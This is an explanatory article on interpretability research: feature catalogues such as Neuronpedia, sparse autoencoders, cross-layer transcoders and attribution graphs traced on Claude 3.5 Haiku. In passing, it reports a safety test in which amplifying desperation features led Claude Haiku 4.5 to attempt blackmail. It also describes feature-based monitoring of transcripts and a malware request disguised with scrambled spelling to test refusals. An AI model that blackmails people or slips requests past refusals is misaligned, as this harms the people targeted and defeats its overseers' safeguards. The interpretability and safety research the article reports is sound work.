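The team also wanted an overview to accompany these detailed cases. Olah had set out to spend at least a little time on every neuron in InceptionV1, and *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) grew out of that effort. It sorts the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families, using synthesised images, photographs, and the neurons' connections to adjacent layers.

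| Layer | Neurons | Typical families |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | Edge detectors and colour-contrast detectors |
| conv2d1 | 64 | Edge detectors that tolerate changes in position or in which side is darker |
| conv2d2 | 192 | Line detectors (about a quarter of the layer), tiny curves and corners, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | Curves, small circles, triangles, high-low frequency detectors, detectors for the absence of colour |
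| mixed3b | 480 | Object boundaries, complex curved shapes, fur, eyes, small heads |

The first layer is the easiest to describe. According to Dynamically Typed's *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, a newsletter summary of the overview, 85 per cent of the layer's neurons belong to two groups, while the fifth layer has more than a dozen groups. The first layer's edge detectors are messier than those in other networks, probably because InceptionV1 predates techniques that make deep networks easier to train. A description of a single network includes accidents like this along with anything more general.

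Some families have very simple circuits. A neuron that detects black-and-white images has large negative weights from many colour detectors and almost no large positive ones, so it is active when those detectors are inactive. Other families show why it is risky to name a neuron after the images that activate it. The triangle detectors, for example, respond to triangles, but later neurons mostly seem to use them to detect several edges at once.

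The researchers describe their families as ad hoc. They suspect that some reflect real divisions within the network, but many are just convenient categories, and they had examined some neurons for only a few minutes. *Branch Specialization*, a later article in the thread, offers evidence that at least some groups are real. InceptionV1 splits many of its layers into four parallel branches, and according to Dynamically Typed, all 30 curve-related features in mixed3b are in the same branch. The researchers had grouped these neurons by what they respond to, and the grouping matched a physical division of the network.

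Human judgement also caught errors made by Net Dissect, an earlier automated system. Net Dissect labels each unit with the concept from a fixed list that it correlates with most. One mixed3b neuron correlated best with cats, but on inspection it seemed to detect whiskers pointing left. Several others looked like ordinary curve or boundary detectors, but had only weak correlations with objects that such an early layer was unlikely to detect.

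In his 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood only about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80 per cent coverage in early vision. If that 80 per cent applies to the first five layers, around 200 of the neurons in those layers had no good description, and the team understood about a quarter of the neurons in the rest of the network. These were the team's own judgements, and "quite well" is not a precise standard. Neurons were already hard to describe in mixed3b, where many were too complex for a simple description like "line" but not yet specific to any object. Some seemed to be early steps towards detecting animal body parts but still responded to many other things.

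### Beyond single neurons

Polysemantic neurons, like the one that responds to both cats and cars, were the main reason that the method stalled. Olah also raised the more worrying possibility that the network might contain features researchers never notice, because each is spread across many neurons and is only a small part of any one of them. Studying each neuron for longer would not reveal these features.

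Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the same five layers with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small added network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations, x, as a sum of features:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each d is a feature's direction, each f is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training penalises using many features at once, so only a few are active on any input. Gorton allowed between two and eight times as many features as neurons, depending on the layer.

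Some of the new features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others detected curves at orientations between those of the known detectors, so the curve family did include members that nobody could find by looking at individual neurons. Gorton also split some hard-to-describe neurons into separate features. One neuron that could not be categorised in the overview contributed to several features for edges, colour contrast and brightness gradients.

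The neurons that respond to curves in two orientations were a good test because superposition was the obvious explanation for them. For one such neuron, the autoencoder found a separate feature for each orientation and a third that combined them. When Gorton increased the penalty, the combined feature became weaker and the separate ones stronger. This suggests that the combined feature was a fault of the autoencoder, but also shows that the features researchers find depend on a setting they choose. Gorton presents these results as examples and doesn't claim to measure how often the method succeeds. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) applies a similar approach to the deeper layers mixed4a to mixed4e and reports that similar features tend to be in branches of the same type.

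*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Cammarata, questions whether there are separate curve features at all. The researchers point out that orientation is continuous, but both neurons and autoencoders divide it into separate ranges. They trained a different kind of added network, whose basic unit is a block of several directions that switches on as a whole. A single block stayed active for curves at every orientation. As the researchers rotated a drawn curve through a full turn, the block's output traced a closed loop, and the position on the loop gave the curve's orientation.

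They then broke the loop down into simple waves. If θ is the curve's orientation, the output is a sum of terms in cos(θ) and sin(θ), cos(2θ) and sin(2θ), and so on. The first three pairs accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variation. Turning a curve through 180 degrees doesn't change the value of the second pair. Fel and colleagues think this explains why some of the network's curve neurons respond to a curve in both orientations.

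On this account, the basic unit is a small region of activation space, and Olah and colleagues were wrong in their first claim to identify features with single directions. The evidence is strong for curves, which researchers can rotate and measure at will, though Fel and colleagues expect that other kinds of data will need other kinds of unit. Most of the earlier work still holds. The ten neurons still exist, their weights are still arranged to detect tangent curves, and Olah and colleagues had always treated them as a family that covers one continuous range. But the number of curve features in mixed3b now depends on the method. Counting neurons gives ten, using a sparse autoencoder gives more, and Fel and colleagues count one.

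## Catalogues of features as research output

A feature catalogue is a browsable collection of a network's features, with evidence of what each one responds to. A small team compiled one such catalogue, the taxonomy of InceptionV1's early neurons, largely by hand. Researchers have since published catalogues with millions of entries, far too many for people to check one by one. Many public catalogues are on Neuronpedia, an open-source website that Johnny Lin created in 2023.

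### What an entry contains

A Neuronpedia entry usually shows the texts that activate a feature most strongly, one or more short labels, how often the feature is active, and which output tokens it makes more or less likely. Visitors can enter their own text to see whether the feature activates, or amplify the feature to see how the model's output changes. For some models, they can also find the feature in attribution graphs, which show how features influenced one another on a particular prompt.

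Feature 1566 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model, shows how much labels can differ. Four language models have labelled it:

| Labelling model | Label |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The "Golden Gate" landmark in San Francisco |
| GPT-4o mini | The term "Golden", particularly for awards and achievements |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | "Golden" followed by sports teams or awards |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | "Golden" plus the name of an award or entity |

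The feature was active on roughly 2,500 of the about 4.7 million tokens Neuronpedia used for this entry, or 0.053 per cent. The tokens it promotes most include "rod" and "retriever", along with fragments of code and foreign words. "Rod" and "retriever" would complete "goldenrod" and "golden retriever", so the feature probably responds to the word "Golden" more generally than its labels suggest, since none of them mentions either term. The list of promoted tokens comes from multiplying the feature's direction by the model's final matrix, so it leaves out the effects of the layers in between.

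Other entries are clearer. One feature in layer 2 is labelled "references to density in a scientific context", and Neuronpedia lists "density" and its Chinese, Spanish and French equivalents among the tokens it promotes. Some are much worse. For a feature in the larger Gemma 3 27B, the same labelling model produced both "place names" and "Sortino, Clydesdales, barycentric", and Neuronpedia has no score for either label.

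### From vision neurons to millions of features

The early catalogues covered vision networks. For the Activation Atlas (2019), researchers at Google and OpenAI collected InceptionV1's activations on a million images, arranged them on a map with similar activations close together, and synthesised an image for each area. The atlas therefore showed combinations of neurons that are active together. OpenAI Microscope (2020) showed neurons individually. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes it as a collection of synthesised images for all the units of several networks.

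Catalogues of language models needed a unit other than the neuron, because so many of these models' neurons are polysemantic. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers used sparse autoencoders to break down a layer of 512 neurons in a tiny language model, and focused their analysis on a dictionary of 4,096 features. A year later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they did the same for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Because Claude's weights are private, outsiders could read the published entries but not run their own experiments on the features.

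Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, according to *Making LLMs Explainable*. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers every layer of Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. Its dictionaries each contain from about 16,000 to a million features (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). By January 2026, people could browse more than 64 million of these features on Neuronpedia, according to Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*.

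Neuronpedia began as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, and it has recently returned to neurons. In November 2026, it announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations on its blog, *The Residual Stream*.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces the entries

A sparse autoencoder calculates the feature activations, f, with an encoder. A decoder then rebuilds the layer's activations, x, from f and the features' directions, which are the columns of W_dec:

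f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

In the basic version, training adjusts both parts to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second penalises the total activation of the features, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the two-neuron layer with "dog" along (1, 0) and "car" along (0.6, 0.8) also stores "bird" along (0, 1). An encoder that can tell them apart is:

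dog = ReLU(2.5x₁ − 1.5)
car = ReLU(3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4)
bird = ReLU(5x₂ − 4)

A picture of a car gives the activations (0.6, 0.8). The encoder turns these into 0 for "dog", 1 for "car" and 0 for "bird", and the decoder rebuilds (0.6, 0.8) exactly. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0.1. Setting "dog" to 0.6 and "bird" to 0.8 would rebuild the activations equally well, but the total activation would be 1.4 and the loss 0.14, so the penalty favours the one-feature description. This encoder works only if the features rarely occur together. For a dog next to a car, it gives 2.5 and 4 instead of 1 and 1.

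The penalty also makes active features slightly too weak. Lowering "car" from 1 to 0.95 adds an error of 0.0025 but reduces the penalty by 0.005, so training would favour the lower value. McDougall and colleagues instead penalise the number of active features, whatever their strength, and give each feature a threshold below which it stays at zero.

Neither loss measures whether a feature is meaningful. Training favors features that can reconstruct the activations with only a few active at a time, and researchers hope the network uses these same features.

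### Features as specimens

The features in a dictionary depend on the dictionary's size, and can differ between laboratories studying the same model. Museum collections and genome databases are useful partly because their contents don't depend on the cataloguer in this way. A museum that doubles its storage space still has the same beetles, and two laboratories that sequence the same DNA should get nearly the same result.

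When researchers train a larger dictionary, broad features often split into narrower ones. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of separate features for commas and question marks, with no general feature for punctuation. Some splits may reveal real subtypes, just as a closer look at one species sometimes reveals two. Others are arbitrary. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *DECODE* how two features might each respond to some mathematical terms and not others, with no discernible difference between the two groups. Each feature's catalogue entry would still look sensible on its own.

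A related problem, absorption, leaves gaps in a general feature. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) gives the example of a feature for words starting with S that is not active on the word "short" because a more specific feature is active instead. This lowers the loss because one feature can rebuild the same activations as two with less total activation. If the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular and each has length 1, using both features gives a total activation of 2, while a single feature along the diagonal gives about 1.4. Someone reading the entry for "starts with S" would see only examples that fit, so they would not see the gap.

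Shi and colleagues report average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measurement compares features with directions that researchers found using labelled examples, so some of the mismatch may reflect human categories that the network doesn't use. Small dictionaries instead merge features that often occur together. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute, and finds that larger dictionaries for vision models can match such changes less well. McDougall and colleagues list splitting as an open problem but note that small dictionaries miss some features entirely, so they publish dictionaries of several sizes.

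The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its random initial weights. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only those weights. They counted a feature as reappearing if another run had a feature with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Of the 16,384 features in a dictionary, about 52 per cent reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in 5 per cent of them or fewer. After much longer training, about 8 per cent were still in the second group.

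This instability is less damaging than it sounds, because the unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them did much less harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones. As a group, the unstable features also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but the autoencoders apparently divided that region differently each time.

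The instability also depends on the type of autoencoder. With the basic loss above, only 0.3 per cent of features were unstable, but the reconstruction captured 83 per cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for the main type tested. Other proposed remedies need checking. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) argues that one method seemed stable only because every run started from the same dictionary. *Aligned Training* (2026) reports that a different change to the training improved agreement between runs.

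Even deciding whether two entries describe the same feature is difficult. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that two features can have the same direction but never be active on the same input, or have perpendicular directions but always be active together. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only directions, so another definition of sameness could give different figures. A gene has a position in the genome that other laboratories can look up, whereas "feature 1566" means nothing outside its own dictionary. Neurons are easier to refer to because they belong to the network itself, but a polysemantic neuron may have no simple label.

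### How models write and score the labels

At first, Neuronpedia asked people for labels through an online game. Players wrote more than 3,000, and over half scored better than GPT-4's on OpenAI's automated test, according to Neuronpedia. But volunteers could not label millions of features, so language models now write most of the labels.

In OpenAI's 2023 method, one model reads examples that activate a neuron and writes a label. Another model uses only the label to predict how active the neuron will be on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced an open-source system with five more scoring methods. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues use a simpler test, in which a model reads the label and a shuffled list of texts and tries to pick out those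 that activate the feature.

High scores for feature labels are weaker evidence than they look. In one common test, a model is given a snippet with certain tokens marked and decides whether they fit the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia. Nearly all the activating snippets were 17 tokens long, with the strongest activation exactly in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked was right 97.9 per cent of the time, averaged over activating and non-activating snippets, compared with 83.8 per cent for the language models that read the labels. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. Under a different assumption about where they were, the rule's score fell to 88 per cent.

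The models rarely followed this shortcut in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer, so they were probably using the labels. Chen also tested one commercial model on natural text without the position clue. Its predictions correlated at 0.33 with the real activations, but at only 0.01 when Chen shuffled the labels. The labels contain information about the activations but leave much of the variation unexplained.

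Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Almost none of the features were stable across runs, but their labels could still score highly. A high-scoring label therefore doesn't prove that the feature reflects anything the network learned. Scores are also hard to compare between catalogues. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in scores to choices in the labelling and scoring process.

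Most labels are based on the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and may not hold for other text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests this by asking a language model to write new texts similar to those examples, then counting how many activate the feature. Some features that looked easy to interpret often failed to activate on the new texts. In preliminary experiments, also showing the model an automated label made its texts less likely to activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to match that label did not activate the feature, because it responded to text about the programming language Dart.

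Neuronpedia's developers acknowledged in their launch announcement that a feature's strongest examples can mislead, so they let visitors test features on new text. They have also replaced some poor labels. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that the usual methods gave features in a Python-only model labels like "snippets of code", so they wrote a labelling method for Python that produced more useful ones, such as "for loop and its iterable". Such corrections are possible because the features, like museum specimens, remain available to examine.

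### What researchers use the catalogues for

Anthropic uses features in safety audits. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that researchers usually start with a transcript in which a model behaves worryingly and look for important features that are active in it. They then use those features to monitor other transcripts or to build attribution graphs. Even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, and many of the features are "boring" ones about syntax or particular words.

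One study tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before training the autoencoder. In one example, a model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The most active ordinary features concerned numbers and arithmetic, while the top averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. An AI judge preferred the averaged features as a description of a turn 77 per cent of the time, but the ordinary features were better for identifying a particular turn among ten, with 95 per cent accuracy against 74.

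To audit a model, researchers also need to know how a feature affects its behaviour, and a standard catalogue entry is a poor guide to that. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, compared two features with similar examples and promoted tokens, all related to green. Suppressing one changed a Claude model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red. Suppressing the other did not affect that answer, but it changed the model's answer to a question about green's hexadecimal colour code.

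They then assembled ten groups of similar-looking features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to predict which one in each group would change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5, it scored 0.457 with the strongest examples alone and 0.446 with the promoted tokens as well. Adding each feature's connections to later features improved the score to 0.355. The test was small and the groups were deliberately difficult, but the result is a good reason to include connections in every entry. In a separate safety test, the researchers amplified several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. Only the feature whose connections suggested acting on desperation, instead of just discussing it, led the model to attempt blackmail.

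Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team has given lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders and similar tools for building these catalogues. McDougall and colleagues write that researchers have not agreed on a reliable measure of a dictionary's quality. They would rather researchers used the catalogues to investigate real failures, such as hallucinations and jailbreaks, and compared the results with those of simpler methods.

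## How an attribution graph is built and tested

A feature catalogue describes features one at a time, so researchers need attribution graphs to see how features combine to produce a particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method Anthropic used to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Lindsey and colleagues introduce attribution graphs with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might first identify the state as Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence during training. The answer is the same either way, so researchers have to examine the model's internal computation to tell which happened.

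### Replacing the MLP layers

Sparse autoencoders are awkward for building attribution graphs because an MLP layer lies between one set of features and the next, and one feature's effect on another through that layer depends on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the layer, using a sparse set of features to predict the MLP's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already used transcoders to analyse circuits that pass through MLP layers.

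Ameisen and colleagues use a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ the feature activations and ŷ_ℓ the predicted MLP output, then:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)
ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above the feature's threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training balances accuracy against sparsity, as it does for a sparse autoencoder, but across all layers at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

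The cross-layer design shortens the graphs. Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer represents every stage as a new feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the separate transcoders produced a path of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer.

Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on one H100 chip for a model with 2 billion weights, and over 3,800 hours for a model with 9 billion. Open libraries such as *CLT-Forge* (2026) let other groups train their own.

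Substituting the transcoder's predictions for all the MLP outputs gives a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. For a small 18-layer language model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers had left out tokens that the original predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence. Still, errors in early layers grow as they pass through later ones.

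### Error nodes, frozen attention and edges

To study one prompt, the researchers run the original model on it and measure the gap between the copy's predicted MLP output and the real output at every layer and token. They correct the copy by adding each gap back in as an error node. They also hold fixed, at their values from the original run, how much each attention head attends to each position and the scaling factors that normalise the model's activations.

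The result is the local replacement model, whose output exactly matches the original model's. Because the corrections guarantee this match, it is not evidence that the two models compute the output in the same way.

With these values frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from the prompt's tokens, earlier features and error nodes. Each contribution is an edge in the graph. For a source feature s and a target feature t, the edge is:

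A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the source's activation, and w is the linearised weight, which gives the change in the target's input for each unit of source activation. It is calculated as:

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓᵀ J_ℓ e_t

The vector d_s,ℓ is what the source writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that the target reads. The matrix J_ℓ carries the signal between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer just before the target's.

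Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2. A "state" feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.25 contributes 0.5, and an error node contributes −0.3. The total input to the "Texas" feature is 2 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 2.2, most of it from "Dallas". If the "Texas" feature's threshold is 1, the input exceeds it, so the feature's activation is also 2.2.

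### Pruning and supernodes

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edges and scale those entering each node so that they add up to 1. To find a node's influence on the output, they multiply the edges along each path between the two and add up the results. If "Dallas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 0.4 of the input to "Austin", that path gives "Dallas" an influence of 0.2 on "Austin". The researchers then drop nodes and edges with little influence. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes, and the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20 per cent.

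A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar ones by hand into supernodes. The "Texas" supernode contains features for various Texas topics, none specific to Dallas or Austin. One feature in the "say Austin" supernode responds to landmarks in central Texas, but its important effect on this prompt is to promote the token "Austin". The same feature might therefore belong to another supernode in a different prompt's graph.

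Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that could produce all the groupings they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes an automatic method intended to reduce the manual work. Lindsey and colleagues at least fixed their groups and labels before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the groups or labels to fit the results.

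Their simplified graph for the Dallas prompt has four main parts:

- The "Dallas" features, with some help from "state", activate the "Texas" features.
- The "capital" features activate "say a capital".
- "Texas" and "say a capital" together promote "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin".
- A shortcut runs from "Dallas" straight to "say Austin".

According to the graph, then, the model reasons in two steps and also uses a shortcut.

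### Suppressing Dallas and replacing Texas

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. They suppressed each supernode by setting its features to −2 times their original activations. Before any intervention, Haiku gave "Austin" a 98 per cent probability.

Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital". Haiku then completed the sentence with other state capitals, mainly Albany (34 per cent) and Sacramento (33 per cent). Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Suppressing "say a capital" stopped Haiku from completing the sentence with any capital.

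If Haiku really uses an intermediate "Texas" step, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer to that state's capital. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas" to find features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed "Texas" and activated the California features. Haiku answered "Sacramento" with 97 per cent probability. Other places worked too:

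| Features activated in place of "Texas" | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

This is strong evidence for the two-step route, because a memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain why California features lead to Sacramento. The last three swaps are weaker evidence, since they required much stronger activations. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for places other than US states fit less naturally into this circuit. The shortcut did not keep the answer at "Austin", but the swaps are a weak test of it because setting "Texas" to a negative value pushes against "Austin" harder than removing "Texas" would.

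### When agreement is trivial

Some of the agreement between graph and experiment results from how the experiment is designed. A cross-layer feature affects many layers, so researchers have to choose the last layer at which to intervene. Up to and including that layer, they hold the MLP outputs at their original values, apart from the change they are making. Later MLP layers respond normally.

Suppose Lindsey and colleagues suppress the "Dallas" feature up to layer 12, and a "Texas" feature reads the residual stream at layer 10. The experiment then repeats the calculation that produced the edge from "Dallas" to "Texas", so the direct effect must agree with the graph. The effect on a feature at layer 15 can differ from the graph's prediction, because mechanisms missing from the graph may outweigh the predicted effect, or a chain of steps in the graph may not exist in the real model. They therefore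 treat changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, so the Sacramento result counts for more than the drop in "Texas".

The tests are also coarse. Researchers usually change a whole supernode at once, check only whether its effects go in the right direction, and use the layer range that gives the largest effect. In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues compared the graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another with the effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over subsequent layers, so long chains in a graph are less trustworthy than short ones. The sizes of the effects diverged more than their directions, especially with larger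 transcoders.

### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Even those examples capture only a small part of what the model does.

Attribution graphs do not explain why a model attends to particular words. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that the predicted "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows the model copying the letter B, but not how it identified the right date.

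Reconstruction errors hide other steps. The largest Haiku transcoder had a normalised error of 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph is free of such errors, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) uses them too. The replacement score counts only complete paths from prompt to output that contain no error nodes, while the completeness score gives partial credit. One example graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. Errors can be much worse on unusual text. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace why the model refused.

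Features also split, as they do in sparse autoencoders. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Supernodes work around this, but different features may be active on another prompt, so it is hard to check whether a mechanism is general.

A graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, a suppressed feature that would normally stop the model from answering won't appear unless researchers already suspect its role and add it.

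### Faithful outputs from unfaithful mechanisms

A transcoder can match a layer's output without using the layer's mechanism, just as two programs can sort a list correctly by different methods. Researchers call this mechanistic unfaithfulness. A transcoder has to match the model after every layer, which limits how far their mechanisms can diverge but doesn't guarantee that they are the same.

In a simple example from *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a network computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder normally learned the same two ReLU terms. But when 5 per cent of its training examples were one repeated input, with 1s in the first three positions and 0s elsewhere, it learned an extra feature for that input. The transcoder memorised the input, although the network had not, because using one special feature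 is sparser than using three general ones.

Olah removed the false feature by also training the transcoder to match the network's response to small input changes, though this slightly distorted other features. He presents the work as very preliminary.

A cross-layer transcoder has more freedom to diverge, because a feature in an early layer can produce the output of later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that training rewards this divergence. The researchers built a two-layer network that checks whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Its first layer compares the members of each pair, and a single neuron in the second layer combines the results. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output with eight first-layer features that acted as a lookup table and wrote the final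 answer directly. It used no second-layer features, although the original network can't produce the answer without its second-layer neuron. Separate transcoders for each layer did recover the second step.

The sparsity penalty helps explain this. It depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, so one feature that writes with strength 1 to each of four layers adds about √4 = 2 to the penalty. Four separate features, one for each layer, would add about 4.

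The equivalent mistake on the Dallas prompt would connect "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin" and leave out "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues' graph includes "Texas", and the swaps independently support that step. If anything, a bias toward this mistake is a reason to doubt the shortcut.

The evidence from real language models is less conclusive. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In Gemma 2 2B, the two methods led to different explanations of how the model continues the MIT software licence with "sell". The separate transcoders had general features for lists of present-tense verbs, and suppressing these changed the answer to "selling". The same features were active on an invented licence. The cross-layer graph had no equivalent features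 and suggested pure memorisation. The researchers acknowledge that the true mechanism is unknown, so the extra step could be an artefact of the separate transcoders.

On the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new kinds of input, and suggested testing the toy network on such inputs. Another thought the licence example might show only that this transcoder had missed a feature. The researchers replied that a transcoder should show how the model solved the task, and that the penalty makes such omissions more likely. They had proposed penalizing each layer's output separately, but a reader who tried this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

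### Tracing attention

Later work addresses the missing attention step. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the score that determines how much a head attends from one position to another. The score depends on the residual stream at both positions, so they write each as a sum of features and multiply out the result:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W_QK g_j) + bias and error terms

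Here a_i and f_i are the activation and direction of a feature at the attending position, b_j and g_j are the activation and direction of a feature at the position it may attend to, and W_QK is a matrix of the head's weights. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge.

In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice example, heads attended to the option with active "correct answer" features. Moving those features to another option changed the model's choice, but error nodes still hid part of how the model identified the correct answer.

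Signals can pass through so many combinations of heads between distant layers that Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders at every layer to break up the paths. This makes effects through the MLP layers nonlinear, so an edge may hold only for the prompt being studied. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head ignored other positions.

Attention layers can also be replaced. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) train sparse substitutes for attention layers, which split the work of the original heads into smaller parts that are easier to interpret. OpenMOSS has combined these substitutes with transcoders to make what it calls complete replacement models. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues announced that Neuronpedia could produce the resulting graphs for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B, using the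 Dallas prompt as their example. The attention nodes in these graphs list the pairs of features that caused the model to attend from one word to another. Kamath and colleagues had also tried replacing attention layers, but found that errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

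## What the case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku found

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs and interventions to study Claude 3.5 Haiku on tasks ranging from writing verse to diagnosing a patient. Anthropic describes the cases as simple tasks that represent ten "crucial model behaviors".

The researchers call these successful cases a biased sample, shaped by the limits of their tools. They tried to run the interventions only after choosing a case, so the results should have had little influence on the choice. Each case shows that Haiku uses a mechanism on certain prompts, but not how often it does so.

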